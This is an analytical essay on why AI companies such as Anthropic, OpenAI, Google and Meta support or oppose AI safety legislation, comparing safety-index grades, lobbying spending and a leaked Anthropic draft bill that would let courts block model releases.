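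Amodei later took responsibility for two mistakes. The text looked like a complete bill when it was only one part of a larger plan, and its override of state laws was too broad. He said he had not read it, because it was not a major attempt to pass a law. But the offices that received it were already working on AI legislation, so a badly written clause could still have ended up in a bill.

He defends the court process by arguing that an official with unlimited power to block models may approve them carelessly because nobody demands reasons. An agency that must persuade a judge has to do rigorous work and may end up stricter. He gives no examples, and his argument supports requiring officials to give reasons more than it supports requiring those reasons before a block takes effect. Mowshowitz suggests letting the government block a model immediately and the developer challenge the decision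 in court soon afterwards. Officials would still have to justify the block, but the public would be protected in the meantime.

Anthropic had a particular reason to want limits on officials, since the government had used export controls against two of its models in June. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers, although Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Unless the text dealt with this overlap clearly, the courts would have had to decide whether the government could use export controls this way again.

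In December Amodei promised that Anthropic would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter. He also promised support for compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods to slow down AI that improves itself, and delays when a model is unsafe. These promises go well beyond the October draft. Between October and December, Anthropic faced weeks of criticism, and Democrats won control of Congress, which made a stronger law more realistic. Anthropic may have wanted such rules all along, as Amodei says, or it may have moved toward what had become popular.

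### Ratings compared with positions

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed independent rating of AI companies' self-governance. The lobbying figures below combine quarterly amounts from Axios and *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* with half-year amounts from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 | Record on the five sets of rules |
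|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | $3.5 million | Mostly supportive |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | $2.2 million | Mixed |
| Google | C (2.01) | C+ | $6.5 million | Signed the EU code; mostly against state rules |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | $13.1 million | Mostly opposed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | No comparable figure | Mixed |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | About $5 million | Signed the EU code; against separate state rules |

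The companies' overall grades match their positions on regulation fairly well, but partly because the reviewers knew those positions. The Future of Life Institute says that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from the companies' "legislative stance". It advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. If opposing a bill lowers a company's grade, companies that oppose bills will tend to get lower grades even when their safety work is good.

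The grade for risk assessment is a better test, because it depends mainly on how companies evaluate their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all get a C+, but the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI slightly higher for its broader set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. OpenAI still disagrees with Anthropic about the Massachusetts bill, even though it should be at least as supportive as Anthropic if good testing makes a company support rules on testing.

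The reviewers also had more information on some companies than on others. Axios reports that xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so its low grade could partly reflect secrecy. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, which has campaigned for several of these bills. Averaging the grades limits the effect of any one reviewer's views but does not remove it.

Comparing a company's positions over time avoids some of these problems, because its founders and main business usually stay the same. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. A few months later it proposed a law that would let a court block a model's release, and Amodei says no other large AI company had yet supported such a measure. So Anthropic's support for binding rules grew after it loosened this limit on itself. This makes sense if a company finds it too expensive to pause alone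 but would accept a pause that its competitors must also follow. It doesn't fit the simpler idea that a company supports rules because it already follows them.

### Conviction, advantage, reputation or avoidance

AI companies might support regulation for the same reasons a clean manufacturer might support a climate law. They may believe the danger is real, or they may want to burden competitors, gain a good reputation or avoid stricter rules. There is evidence for and against each of these motives.

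Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that AI regulation comes from big companies, so they have no need to capture it later. This fits OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework and Anthropic's draft better than it fits SB 1047, which legislators and safety groups wrote and most large developers fought.

Anthropic has not publicly objected to the parts of SB 53 that exempt small competitors, as would be expected if it mainly wanted to burden them. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the RAISE Act partly because large fines could hurt smaller companies. A more plausible motive is to gain an advantage over large competitors. Anthropic already publishes long safety reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor with fewer safety staff. But such a law would give Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI, which has a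 similar amount of testing in place.

SB 1047 would have been harder for Meta to follow than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. For years Meta released the weights of its main models for anyone to download and change, and a developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers or control how they are used. This difficulty may be enough to explain Meta's opposition to the bill, without any special hostility to safety.

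Anthropic says it supports regulation out of conviction. The best evidence for this would be support for a law that costs the company more than it gains. In the documents for its stock market listing, quoted by Lansing, Anthropic warns investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". This warning is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, knowing that investors may sue over one they left out.

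In the same documents, Anthropic also warns that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less open competitors face. This matches the theory of why a low-cost firm may hide its costs. If Anthropic is right, its openness has put it at a disadvantage, which a law requiring every developer to disclose the same information would remove. Anthropic could therefore want such a law for both commercial and sincere reasons.

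A company that cares only about its reputation should support stricter regulation in public than in private. The leaked draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not intend to publish it. Cimino and Amodei both accept that the draft would have overridden state laws more broadly than the company's public proposal, as the reputation explanation predicts. But the draft also contained stricter rules on security and automated research than the FRONTIER Act, and a company that wanted only good publicity had no reason to add them to a confidential text. Amodei's efforts on SB 1047 were also mostly private, although the main account of them is his own.

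The desire to avoid stricter rules explains the timing of several proposals. OpenAI published its federal framework in June 2026, just after Illinois approved mandatory outside evaluation. Anthropic's draft was circulating by September, when stronger state laws looked likely, and would have overridden some of them. But Anthropic also helped make those laws more likely by promoting stronger state bills. A company could do this to make a federal law more attractive to its competitors, but the strategy would be risky because the state laws might survive.

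No single motive explains all of Anthropic's choices. Its support for the Massachusetts bill seems to come from conviction or a wish to avoid being undercut, while the limits on government power in its draft seem meant to protect itself. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic wants stricter rules for the whole industry but is wary of giving officials power they could use against it in particular. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have mostly acted as if they prefer one national rule, and they have been less willing to say how strict it should be.

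### Support for rules beyond a company's own practice

At least two developers, or their leaders, have supported rules that demanded more than the developer was already doing. For example, Musk wrote on X in August 2024 that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, although xAI had not yet published even a draft of the safety document that the bill would have required. He may have been sincere, since he had warned about the dangers of AI for a decade, but he was also suing OpenAI and may have welcomed a law that burdened it.

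Anthropic's support for more frequent outside evaluation is the other example. The Massachusetts bill calls for assessments every four months, which goes beyond the yearly procedural check and occasional outside reviews in Anthropic's own policy. Illinois's law is a similar case, but the claim that Anthropic played a key part in passing it comes from Amodei.

A company risks less by supporting a rule that is unlikely to pass or to be used. Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic's proposal to let courts block models goes beyond anything a company does voluntarily, since no company can give a court that power by itself. But under the October draft, the government would rarely have met the conditions. Waiting periods for AI that improves itself would be a harder test of Anthropic's support for regulation, because they would slow its own research. Amodei has promised to support them, but his promise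 will mean more if Anthropic still backs a specific bill after seeing how long the wait would be.

Even a perfect record of such choices would prove little about companies in general, because the index covers only five of the six companies in the table. If ratings and political positions were unrelated, the company with the best rating would still be the most supportive of regulation one time in five. Adding more bills doesn't solve the problem, because a company's positions on five similar rules are closer to one observation than to five.

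Self-governance and support for regulation may also have the same cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they were more worried about safety. That worry could have led them to write a safety policy and, separately, to support regulation. If so, Anthropic might have lobbied the same way without publishing a policy, and a company that adopted a policy only to please customers might not lobby for regulation.
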